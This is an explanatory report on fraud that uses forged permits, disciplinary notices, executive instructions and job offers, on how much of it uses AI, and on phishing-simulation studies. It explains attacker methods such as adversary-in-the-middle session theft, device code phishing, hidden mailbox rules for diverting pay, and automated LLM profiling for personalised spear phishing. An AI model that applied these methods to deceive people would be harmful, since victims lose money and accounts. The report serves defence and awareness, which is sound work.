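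A recipient has to compare the sender's whole address with the one the institution has published, because an official-looking name is not enough. Many of the fake permit emails came from addresses ending in "@usa.com", which is easy to spot. But people who expect every genuine American address to end in ".gov" will reject real messages. Official emails from Virginia Beach end in "@VBgov.com", according to the City of Virginia Beach's *Be In The Know*. The City of Tucson's *City Warns of Phishing Emails Requesting Payment* (2026) explains that its permit invoices come from a private software supplier's domain.

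The payment method is a better guide than the notice's appearance. The FBI says that American officials never ask for payment by prepaid card, cryptocurrency or courier. Local offices may rule out other methods too. The Sonoma County District Attorney's *Permit Fees Scam* (2026) adds that the county's permit office does not accept wire transfers or payment apps such as Venmo and Zelle. An applicant who knows this can reject an invoice that asks for one of these methods, however convincing it looks. But a request for an ordinary card payment doesn't show that a notice is genuine, since a fake site can ask for a card number too.

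Knowing the normal procedure also helps people recognise a forged notice. David Genova, a developer in Montclair, New Jersey, had completed more than 30 projects in the town when he received a fake request for a wire transfer. He told a local news outlet that he had never seen such an email and had already paid his fees. Someone who has never dealt with a criminal court lacks that kind of experience.

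Such a person can still notice an attempt to isolate them. The permit fraudsters insisted on email, the fake lawyers of False Witness used confidentiality agreements, and the callers in the FBI's September alert kept victims on the line and told them not to talk to their families or banks. Some genuine legal papers limit whom a recipient may tell, but the recipient can still hang up, find the court's number independently and ask whether the papers are real.

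## Recognising forged notices from employers and business partners

Odd payment methods give away a fake court or permit office, but they are less help in spotting a forged workplace notice, which can ask for something ordinary. Companies pay suppliers by wire every day, and employees sign in to read documents so often that they hardly think about it.

### The "code of conduct" campaign

Between 14 and 16 April 2026, attackers emailed more than 35,000 people at over 13,000 organisations in 26 countries about disciplinary cases that did not exist. Microsoft, which tracked the campaign, found that 92% of the targets were in the United States. Health care and life sciences accounted for 19% of targets and financial services for 18%.

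The attackers used sender names such as "Internal Regulatory COC" and "Workforce Communications". One subject line was "Reminder: employer opened a non-compliance case log". The emails announced a "code of conduct review", included names from the recipient's own organisation, and told the recipient to open a "personalized attachment", which was a PDF with a title such as "Disciplinary Action – Employee Device Handling Case".

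The attackers also vouched for their own emails. They wrote at the top that the message had been "issued through an authorized internal channel" and that its links and attachments had passed a review. They also put a green banner at the bottom claiming that Paubox, a real service that encrypts medical email, had encrypted the contents. Anyone can add such assurances to an email. The Paubox name may have worked best on the targets in health care, who were most likely to know it.

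An employee who opened the PDF had several more steps to go through.

| What the employee saw | Probable purpose |
|---|---|
| A summary of the review in the PDF, with a link to "Review Case Materials" | To keep the link out of the email itself |
| A CAPTCHA, a test that tells people from software, supposedly to confirm "a valid session" | To stop security software from inspecting the next page |
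| A page describing the documents as encrypted, with a "Review & Sign" button | To make a request to sign in seem natural |
| A box for the employee's email address, then a second CAPTCHA | To identify the account and block software again |
| A message that verification had succeeded and the "case" was being prepared | To imitate a working case system |
| An invitation to book a meeting about the case by signing in with Microsoft | To steal the sign-in |

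The last page also assured employees that the company's "centralized compliance tracking system" held all the materials. Help Net Security's *Microsoft*, a news report on the campaign, adds that employees had five minutes to sign in before the link supposedly expired.

The final step was an adversary-in-the-middle attack, in which the attackers relay a real login page and steal the proof that the user has signed in. It generally works like this:

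1. The employee opens a page on the attackers' server, which fetches the real login page and displays it.
2. The employee types a password, and the server passes it to Microsoft.
3. Microsoft asks for a second proof, such as a code from the employee's phone. The employee enters the code, and the server passes that on too.
4. Microsoft accepts the sign-in and issues a session token, a piece of data that spares the user from signing in again at every click. The server keeps a copy.

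The attackers can then load the token into their own browser and use the account without the employee's phone. The login page looks right because its contents come from Microsoft, but the address in the browser belongs to the attackers. Codes sent by text or generated by an app don't stop this, but passkeys do, because they work only at the genuine address.

The figure of 35,000 counts the people the attackers tried to reach. Microsoft did not say how many of them signed in.

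Microsoft also doesn't say that AI wrote the emails. It describes polished templates, which a person could have designed. The company does mention AI when it sees signs of it. In *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025), it judged that attackers had probably used AI-generated code to disguise a malicious file. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* covers another campaign that Microsoft linked to AI, also in April 2026. That Microsoft didn't mention AI in the disciplinary notice campaign is slight evidence that none was used, and the campaign doesn't count as a documented AI case.

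An alert employee could have noticed the fraud before opening the PDF, because some of the emails came from addresses ending in "@cocinternal.com", which sounds internal but belonged to no recipient's employer. Email authentication (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) checks whether the domain named as sender authorised a message. The attackers apparently controlled the domains, so their emails passed. A call to the personnel department would have exposed the fraud, but someone accused of misconduct may be too embarrassed to ask anyone about it, even if the attacker never demands secrecy.

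In a less careful campaign in June, attackers emailed more than 107,000 people at nearly 19,000 organisations under the name "Internal Affairs – Financials & Staff Updates", according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). The attachments, a supposed meeting recording and a calendar invitation, were part of a chain that delivered malware. The sending domain contained "pokerdepot", and the recording's file name had an unfilled placeholder for the date. An employee could have spotted either sign, but attackers could easily remove both from future emails.

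### How business email compromise begins

The main forms of business email compromise are a fake instruction from an executive, a fake notice that a supplier's bank details have changed, and payroll diversion, which redirects an employee's salary.

The first email rarely mentions the invented policy or deadline. That tends to come later, after the employee has replied and the exchange has begun to feel like a conversation with a colleague. Microsoft found that between April and June 2026, 87 to 92% of opening messages were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?", and only 3 to 8% asked for a particular transaction or document. Employees who have learned to look for suspicious payment requests may see nothing wrong with the first message.

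### False instructions from executives

The fraudster poses as a chief executive or finance director and asks someone in accounts to help with a confidential deal. The fabricated rule is usually that the employee must keep the deal secret. Real mergers have strict rules about who may know of them, so an employee can believe that asking a colleague would be a breach. The fraudster also uses this rule to explain why the payment has to skip the normal approvals.

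The best-known AI case dates from January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but dropped those doubts after a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people's faces and voices. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and learned of the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police said that the figures on the screen gave orders and hardly interacted with the employee. In May 2024 Arup confirmed it was the company involved.

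The employee's first suspicion was correct. The call seemed to resolve it, but the fraudsters had arranged the call, so it did not verify the request through a separate channel. Phoning the finance chief on a number from the company directory would have exposed the fraud.

In November 2026, prosecutors announced charges in a much larger scheme, accusing three people of stealing about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. Its victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida.

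According to the indictment, the fraud began with an email from someone posing as the chief executive, asking the accounting department for help with a confidential transaction. On a phone or video call, the defendants used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. They then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major law firm. A member of the group posed as the lawyer and gave the wire instructions.

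Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports that one defendant, who played most of the lawyers, kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", designed to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees. AI made the executive convincing, but the fraud relied on a person following a script to keep victims from asking for help.

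The defendants allegedly used AI for voices and images, but it is unclear from the published accounts who or what wrote the emails. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", though the scheme as described needs only good imitations of a voice and a face. Police arrested the three in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September. Their extradition was still pending when prosecutors announced the charges, and no court has yet tested them.

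A fake lawyer was also involved in a loss of nearly €100 million at Fideuram, a private bank in Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group. The bank's chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*. Evidently this kind of fraud can work on senior staff too.

Posing as a lawyer helps a fraudster because people expect lawyers to impose secrecy and handle large payments. In the American case, the employee could have become suspicious when the "chief executive" said which lawyer to contact. The lawyer seemed to confirm the deal independently, but the employee knew of him only through the person who needed checking. The employee could have found the law firm's switchboard number and asked for the lawyer by name, or asked the company's own legal department whether the deal existed.

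### Changed supplier bank details

A fraudster posing as a supplier gives the customer a new bank account and waits for the customer to pay an invoice, usually a genuine one, into it. The fraud may go unnoticed until the supplier asks why it hasn't received the money. The fraudster invents a policy to explain the change, such as a required audit of the old account or a compliance rule that obliges customers to update their records. This can sound routine because real suppliers do change banks and send forms about it.

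To impersonate a supplier convincingly, a fraudster first has to learn who owes it money. Microsoft describes a campaign on 1 June 2026 in which a single sender reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. In the first of two waves, the sender posed as a sales executive and asked for the latest aging report, a list of customers with overdue invoices, along with the customers' contact details. With that list, a fraudster could write to each customer as the supplier and quote the correct debt.

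Microsoft describes a script that filled in the names and sent the emails through Amazon's bulk email service, so the sender did not need a language model. The sender also avoided looking up individuals by writing to shared mailboxes such as "accountsreceivable" and "payroll". The emails contained no link or attachment and passed two authentication checks for the domain that sent them. Replies went to other domains, including one that resembled Gmail's, so an employee could have noticed the fraud by checking the reply address before sending the list.

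Security firms have documented criminals using language models to exploit hijacked mailboxes. Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that costs criminals $1,500 plus $500 a month. Earlier research by another firm, Sekoia, found that the service uses one set of language models to score the financial exposure in a stolen mailbox and another model to translate the emails. It then produces three fraud scenarios tailored to that mailbox. A criminal can therefore find out which large invoice is due next week without reading months of correspondence in a foreign language.

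Eye Security describes a kit with similar features, which uses AI to map an organisation's payment flows, invoices and outstanding balances. The criminals then send phishing emails from the victim's genuine Microsoft 365 account, so the messages pass the SPF and DKIM checks. If they hijack a supplier's mailbox, a customer could receive an email from the right address with a correct invoice number, perhaps as a reply in an existing conversation. Only the new bank account would look unusual, and the customer would have to check it by calling the supplier on a number from the contract or an old invoice.

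Criminals also impersonate suppliers to get into a mailbox. On 20 April 2026 an American life sciences company received two nearly identical emails, four minutes apart, which Talos traced to a kit closely related to EvilTokens. The sender posed as an accounts contact at a Wisconsin contractor that the company did business with, and asked when the company would pay some outstanding invoices. The emails failed all three authentication checks, and replies would have gone to an unrelated domain. The link displayed the contractor's real file-sharing address but led to a nearly identical one with "com" added to the contractor's name.

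This kit relies on device code sign-in, a legitimate method for devices that can't show a normal login page. The victim receives a code and enters it on Microsoft's real website, which signs in the attacker's device, so checking the website's address doesn't help. The code itself is the warning sign, since nobody needs to link a new device to their account to read a supplier's invoice.

Microsoft's figures may understate supplier fraud because they classify each business email compromise attack by its first email. By June 2026, fewer than 0.4% of these attacks opened with a request to pay an invoice, down from about 3.6% in March. If a criminal begins with "Are you at your desk?" and sends new bank details the next day, Microsoft counts the attack as generic.

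Spies impersonate professional contacts too. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes banned accounts whose Chinese-speaking users overlapped with groups that target Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities. The users had ChatGPT write short, polite phishing emails from invented academics, conference organisers and industry contacts, and asked it to adjust the tone and use regional vocabulary. But they left implausible contact details in the signatures, which a recipient could have noticed by trying to look up the sender, even if the email was well written.

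### Payroll diversion

In the second wave of the 1 June campaign, the sender tried to divert salaries by posing as each company's chief executive or president and asking for help updating the bank details for salary payments. Such a request hardly needs an invented policy, because people do change banks. A payroll clerk could notice that the reply address was wrong, or wonder why the head of the company was writing to a shared mailbox about a personal bank account. Calling the executive's office before changing anything would stop the fraud even if the clerk missed both signs.

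The other way is to take over an employee's account and change the bank details directly. Fraudsters can use a fabricated compliance notice to get into the account. In 2025 a criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-2657 used 11 hijacked accounts at three American universities to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. One subject line was "Faculty Compliance Notice – Classroom Misconduct Report", and recipients had to follow a link to find out whether the report mentioned them. Other emails warned of an illness on campus, announced changes to pay and benefits, or offered a document from the university's president.

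Some of the hijacked accounts had no second sign-in step. For others, the criminals obtained the sign-in codes through an adversary-in-the-middle page. They then set up a rule in the employee's mailbox to hide or delete emails from Workday, a widely used personnel system that sends a warning when salary payment details change. Next, they opened the employee's Workday profile and replaced the bank account for salary payments. They also registered their own phone numbers to receive future sign-in codes. Microsoft does not report that the criminals used AI.

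In November 2025 the University of British Columbia (UBC) confirmed that the same group had attacked it. UBC (2025) told staff that criminals had compromised several accounts in two weeks, but not Workday or the university's own systems. In one of the emails, someone appeared to share a document called "Employee Salary Adjustment Approval1".

The best time to notice this fraud is when the link opens a login page. An employee can close that page and open the personnel system from a bookmark, where a real notice about pay should also appear. When the group sent an illness warning to 500 people at one organisation, about 10% reported it as possible phishing. Once the criminals have access, the employee may notice nothing wrong until payday. Someone who has signed in through a doubtful link should check the bank details in the personnel system and look for unfamiliar mailbox rules, even if no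 warning email has arrived.

### False recruiters and job offers

A job seeker can be easier to deceive than an employee, because someone who has never worked for a company doesn't know how it hires or pays people and has no colleague to ask.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, probably in Cambodia, that ran a task scam, in which fraudsters offer high pay for trivial online work and later demand money from the "employee". The operation, which OpenAI called "Wrong Number", sent a text message to apparently random British phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's. Anyone who replied was sent to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram.

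The network posed as employers in several industries, including advertising and scooter rental. Its members used ChatGPT mostly to translate between Chinese and languages such as English, Spanish, Swahili and Haitian Creole. One user also asked it to write a group conversation in which invented workers discussed their earnings. Some of the messages to new recruits were apparently standard texts that ChatGPT had not written.

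The scammers introduced the invented rules once a recruit was enthusiastic. Some recruits saw a running total of their supposed earnings or received a small payment. They then had to pay a deposit of up to several hundred dollars, buy cryptocurrency for a "merchant" who would supposedly reimburse them, or cover a "handling fee". OpenAI could not measure the losses, but some recruits demanded refunds, so at least some had probably paid.

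A recruit could have noticed the fraud from the wage. The network offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, while some online sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand. A person who doesn't know the market price can still spot the fraud when the employer asks for money, since an employer should be paying the worker.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) describes fraudsters who posed as recruiters for TikTok. An OpenAI investigator received one of their texts and pasted a screenshot into ChatGPT, which identified it as a scam. OpenAI's own estimate is that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, but this doesn't measure how often its answers are right.

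Companies also receive false job applications. The June report describes accounts whose behaviour matched known North Korean schemes to place IT workers in remote jobs under false identities. The users automated résumé writing, invented employment histories and references, and had ChatGPT help with interview questions as they came up. OpenAI could not tell how often they were hired.

The same people also posed as employers, using ChatGPT to write what looked like job advertisements for contractors, and messages recruiting people in the United States to receive company laptops. The group or its contractors would then control the laptops from abroad. For someone who accepts such a job, the clearest warning is a laptop from a company that has never interviewed them, addressed to a person who doesn't live there.

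## Estimating how much of this fraud uses AI

In many of the cases above, nobody outside the gang knows whether AI wrote the messages. The same uncertainty affects estimates for the fraud as a whole, which differ widely. Complaints to the FBI link AI to about 1% of the money lost to business email compromise, while researchers who tested such emails for AI text found it in at least 14% of them. Some sources claim that more than 80% of phishing in general uses AI.

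### What victims told the FBI

According to the FBI's annual report, IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and losses rose 26% from the year before to $20.877 billion. Business email compromise accounted for 24,768 complaints and about $3.05 billion in losses, an average of about $123,000 per complaint. Impersonation of government officials drew more complaints, 32,424, but cost victims less, $797.9 million in total or about $24,600 per complaint.

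For the first time, the FBI also published separate figures for complaints that mention AI.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Losses | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 million | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
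| Employment fraud | 24,688 | $363 million | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8,649 million | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20,877 million | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, and most of it has little to do with forged notices. The widely quoted total of $893 million is therefore a poor estimate of losses from forged notices.

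IC3 labels a complaint as AI-related when the information in it refers to AI, so the 1% for business email compromise doesn't measure how often criminals use AI. In a statement to The Register, quoted by Shadow AI Watch, the FBI said it relies on complainants' statements and keywords, and that the number could be higher. An accounts clerk who wired money after a well-written email has no way of knowing whether AI wrote it, while one who spoke to an imitation of the chief executive on a video call is more likely to mention AI once the fraud comes out. The 135 complaints therefore probably overrepresent fake voices and faces and underrepresent written text.

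The average loss in those 135 complaints was about $224,000, nearly twice the average for all business email compromise complaints. Fraudsters may save deepfakes for larger thefts, or a few very large losses may have raised the average.

The label can also include cases that didn't involve AI. For example, someone may mention AI in a complaint because a fake investment platform promised profits from an "AI trading bot" that never existed.

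The breakdown also covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. Each complaint can have only one crime type, so 8,868 are missing from the breakdown, and some of these may involve business email compromise.

One criminal case suggests how much the count could miss. The three people charged in November 2026 with impersonating chief executives allegedly stole about $129 million, more than four times the AI-related losses from business email compromise in 2025. Their scheme ran for more than 18 months, so only part of that money could belong in the 2025 figures. Some victims may also have complained without mentioning AI, or not complained at all.

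### Looking for AI in the emails

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Because they studied the emails themselves, they did not have to rely on what victims noticed. They estimated that by April 2025 language models generated at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages.

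Researchers can't ask criminals how they wrote their emails, so the team used dates to check how often each detector was wrong. People almost certainly wrote the malicious emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the share of those emails that a detector flags as AI-written gives its false-alarm rate. The researchers also tested the detectors on AI emails they generated themselves. All three detection methods found a steady rise in AI-written malicious emails after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers took their estimates from the most precise method.

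The estimate depends on the detector's error rates. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written emails and flags 15% of all the emails from a later month. If it catches every AI-written email, the true share of AI-written emails is about 14%, because (15 − 1) / (100 − 1) ≈ 0.14. If it catches only 70% of them, the true share is about 20%, because (15 − 1) / (70 − 1) ≈ 0.20. Researchers who want few false alarms usually have to accept more misses, and an estimate that doesn't correct for those misses will be too low. Hao and colleagues call their figures conservative.

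The false-alarm rate could have changed since 2022. If people now write more like chatbots, a detector will flag more human-written emails than it did then, and the estimate will be too high. Newer models could also make the estimate too low if they write in ways the detectors don't recognise. Short messages, such as the generic first emails in most business email compromise scams, are hard to classify.

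The sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught. Well-written messages and those from hijacked accounts may be more likely to get through, and AI use could be more or less common among them than in the sample. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. Criminals who write in other languages may depend more on AI for translation, or less if their models handle the language badly.

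Hao and colleagues also counted messages rather than criminals. If one gang has a model reword the same email a thousand times, it adds a thousand AI-written messages to the total. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reproduces spam emails that seem to be variants of this kind, and compares the practice to A/B testing, in which marketers try different versions of an advertisement. This may partly explain why the figure for spam is so much higher. Barracuda notes that business email compromise requires more precision, since it typically asks a senior person for a payment.

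An "AI-generated" email may be one that a criminal drafted and a model corrected. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), Hao said that attackers mainly use AI to remove mistakes, not to change their strategies. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than the human ones, but they were no more urgent.

The study's 14% and the FBI's 1% are compatible. If AI had written the emails in 14% of the business email compromise complaints for 2025, that would be about 3,470 complaints, and roughly one in 26 of those victims would have mentioned AI. This is only an illustration, because the 14% is a share of the messages Barracuda detected, many of which presumably deceived nobody. AI-written emails might also succeed more or less often than others.

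### Higher and more recent figures

The 14% figure is now 20 months old. The share is probably higher today, because AI use was still rising when the study's data ended. Barracuda (2026) noted that in February 2026 MIT Technology Review was still citing the April 2025 result for spam.

The figures above 80% are not more recent. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of research on AI for security teams, reports that 82.6% of attacks "incorporated artificial intelligence" between September 2024 and February 2025. Chen and colleagues give 82% as the share of phishing emails that use language models, and attribute the figure to KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training. The two figures are probably the same statistic, but "artificial intelligence" could also include AI-made images or code.

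ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, wrote in 2025 that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of the social engineering seen worldwide, as quoted by the email security company AutoSPF. Social engineering means tricking people rather than breaking into computers. "Reportedly" suggests that ENISA was repeating someone else's figure, possibly KnowBe4's. Without a definition of AI use and a false-alarm rate, nobody can compare these percentages with the 14%, even though some of the data comes from the same months.

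Microsoft has newer evidence, but it doesn't show what share of this fraud uses AI. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in early August 2026. The senders posed as top executives and told accounts departments to make payments of nearly $50,000. They supported the demand with a fabricated email thread about invoices from ServiceNow, a real software company.

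Microsoft inferred the use of AI from signs in the emails. If it was right, this one campaign could noticeably raise that month's share of AI-written messages, even if other gangs changed nothing.

### Why nobody has counted the fabricated rules

Neither the FBI's figures nor Hao and colleagues' study counts invented regulations. IC3 sorts complaints by type of crime, so forged notices fall into several categories. A fake permit invoice would probably be filed under government impersonation, and a fake disciplinary notice used to steal a password under phishing. A forged arrest warrant might count as extortion, which includes threats of criminal prosecution. All of these categories also include frauds that involve no invented rule. Hao and colleagues looked for signs of AI writing, which can appear whether an email cites a nonexistent ordinance or simply asks for money.

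An estimate would require a random sample of the notices, ideally drawn from both complaints and email filters, because complaints overrepresent the frauds that worked and filters contain many that failed. Researchers would then look up every rule, form and case number in official records to see which exist and whether the real ones support the demand. To link invented rules to losses, they would also need to know which recipients complied and how much they paid.

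The researchers would also have to grade the evidence that AI was used. They would rank an AI company's logs well above a detector's score, and put an official's impression of the style last.

IC3 could more easily add a label for complaints that mention a false rule, but that label would have the same weakness as the AI label. Many victims know they paid a fraudster but never learn whether the section number on the invoice was real.

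### AI use and losses caused by AI

Even a perfect count of AI-written notices would not measure how much money people lost because of AI. AI caused a loss only if the victim would otherwise have kept the money, and a person who paid an AI-written invoice might have paid a human-written one too.

In its February 2026 report, OpenAI concluded that AI-generated content did not appear to be the decisive factor in the scams and influence campaigns it investigated. In one influence campaign, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more. For scams, OpenAI judged that the method of distribution plays a significant role regardless of how much AI the scammers use.

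That evidence is useful because OpenAI can see how scammers use its models. However, OpenAI acknowledged that its information was too fragmentary to compare scams reliably, and view counts don't measure losses. The company also has an interest in finding that its product was not decisive.

A scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait" shows how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution to a fraud. The scammers, very likely in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. They used ChatGPT to write advertisements and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and they used an AI chatbot to play a flirtatious receptionist. One scammer also shared with ChatGPT a letter that told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data processing error. It is unclear whether ChatGPT wrote the letter.

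The scammers used AI at almost every stage, but OpenAI thought targeted ads were a key reason people engaged. The scammers aimed these ads at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.

AI can increase losses without making any single message more persuasive. A gang that no longer needs translators can approach more people in more countries, and some of them will pay. AI may also increase losses by making personalisation easier. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, personalised emails drew more clicks than generic ones, whether people or models had written the generic ones, which suggests that the personal details mattered more than the prose.

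The case that AI caused a fraud to succeed is stronger when AI visibly changed the victim's mind, as the deepfake video call did at Arup. But the fraudster in the Baltimore permit case knew about a real application, and that might have been enough without AI. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* reported that Asaf Cidon, one of Hao's co-authors, expected cheap voice cloning to make impersonation much more effective.

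National loss totals don't show how much of this fraud uses AI. Losses to business email compromise were only 3% higher in 2025 than in 2023, although criminals were using more AI-written text. Losses to government impersonation doubled over the same period, from $394 million to $798 million, yet fewer than 1% of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Changes in bank controls, the number of gangs or how many victims complain could have affected either trend more than AI did.

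## Testing which messages deceive staff and whether training helps

An employer can send staff harmless imitations of fraudulent notices and record who clicks. This shows which notices people are most likely to believe, which crime statistics can't. Many organisations already run these tests as part of their security training, and several research teams have used the same method in experiments.

### Ten fake notices at a hospital system

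Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing tests at UC San Diego Health, a large medical organisation in California. Between January and October 2023, the organisation sent 19,789 employees simulated phishing emails, one in each month that tests ran. The ten emails came from a security company's template library, and the organisation randomly divided employees into groups that received them in different orders.

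| What the email claimed | Apparent sender | Recipients | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vacation and sick leave policy | Human resources | 17,923 | 30.8% |
| New dress code, with a warning of disciplinary action | Human resources | 4,954 | 27.7% |
| Speeding ticket, with a fine that would rise | Traffic enforcement | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| New evacuation plan to read and sign | Human resources | 17,359 | 10.3% |
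| Document to review on DocuSign | Stranger at what sounded like a financial firm | 23,526 | 9.6% |
| Medical document to review quickly | An unknown "Dr." | 18,438 | 9.2% |
| Shared document | Stranger | 15,683 | 9.0% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | Human resources | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Stolen password | IT support | 12,720 | 1.9% |
| Suspended Outlook account | IT security | 4,931 | 1.8% |

The two most successful emails announced workplace rules that didn't exist. They used the personnel department's name and a subject that concerns all staff, and needed no personal details. The attackers behind the "code of conduct" campaign of April 2026 chose similar material. But the department's name can't explain the clicks by itself, since the benefits notice also appeared to come from that department and its click rate was only a quarter of the vacation notice's.

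Ho and colleagues didn't ask employees why they clicked, but perhaps few people know offhand whether the leave policy has just changed, while most have often been told to distrust warnings about passwords. The dress code and Outlook emails each went to only about a quarter of the staff, so their click rates are harder to compare with those of the other emails.

In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people who had ignored seven emails clicked on the last one. A low click rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that staff are safe from the next lure.

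The messages were stock templates from 2023, so we can't draw any conclusions about AI writing from the results. The researchers also counted only clicks, and some people who opened the vacation notice might have stopped at a page that asked for their password.

### Emails written by language models

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, compared phishing emails written by a language model with ones written by communications professionals at a large public university with about 9,000 employees. They studied lateral phishing, in which the email comes from a colleague's hijacked account. When the supposed sender was the recipient's supervisor, the model's emails worked about as well as the professionals'. In a scenario based on current events at the university, the model's emails did significantly better.

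The researchers used only a handful of templates, so the results may reflect those particular emails more than the general ability of their writers. They also asked 34 people why they had entered their login details. The main reasons they gave were the sender's identity, the email's apparent relevance and a sense of urgency.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik and colleagues tested whether software could tailor emails to thousands of people. They worked with TU Braunschweig, a German university with 7,741 employees. Starting from an email address, their program searched the web and used language models to write a profile of the person from the first five results. It found public information on 4,010 employees. The models then chose a suitable invented sender and wrote an email, usually about an academic topic such as a conference or a research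 collaboration.

Of the 3,177 people who received an email personalised in this way, 330 clicked, or 10.4%. The paper gives 10.0% because it divides by the number of emails sent, although its other rates use the number delivered. Generic emails had click rates of 3.7% when a model wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. A researcher who spent seven minutes personalising each of 100 emails got 24 clicks from the 99 delivered, or 24.2%.

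In the study by Czybik and colleagues, automatic personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 among people with public information online. Of the 547 people in this group who received a generic email, 32 (5.9%) clicked. The click rate for personalised emails was 4.5 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.3 to 6.8 points. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but their comparison is less fair because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information online, who may use email differently.

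Some of that gap may come from what the emails were about rather than the personal details. The generic emails were a password reset and a survey invitation, while the personalised ones offered academic opportunities.

The 4,010 personalised emails cost $120, or about three cents each, including searches and rented computing time but not the work of building the system. The university had already trained staff and warned them a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates, but it also set its spam filter to let the emails through. The researchers used fairly small models on their own hardware, so a criminal with a stronger model might do better.

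### An experiment with 101 people

The much-quoted result that AI phishing is as good as an expert's comes from a far smaller experiment. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups. The first group received a reworded spam email, and the second received an email written by human experts. The third received emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. The fourth also received emails from the AI system, but the researchers could correct its work.

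The table shows the counts that fit the published percentages, with confidence intervals calculated from them by Wilson's method, which suits small groups.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4 to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35 to 72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35 to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37 to 73% |

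The AI emails clearly drew more clicks than the spam. It is much less certain that they matched the experts' emails, because the true difference in click rates could be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The experts had also written a message meant to suit a wide range of research interests, while the AI system tailored each email to its recipient. A formatting mistake affected the links in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. Oddly, about eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

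The high rates don't apply to an ordinary office, because the participants were expecting mail from strangers about their interests. They had signed up, for a $5 gift card or donation, to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in which field.

The system mainly used GPT-4o for research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing. Both date from 2024, so the results probably understate what current models can do. Heiding and colleagues put the cost at about four cents per email, close to the German figure. They also estimate that AI can make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, but this estimate is less reliable because they assume that clicks bring in money about as often as in legitimate online marketing.

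They also tested language models as detectors, using 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment and two of the legitimate ones.

Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even with no false alarms among them, Claude's actual rate could be as high as 15%. At that rate, someone who receives 50 genuine emails a day would get seven or eight false warnings. Claude often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, but an email from a colleague's hijacked account would lack that clue.

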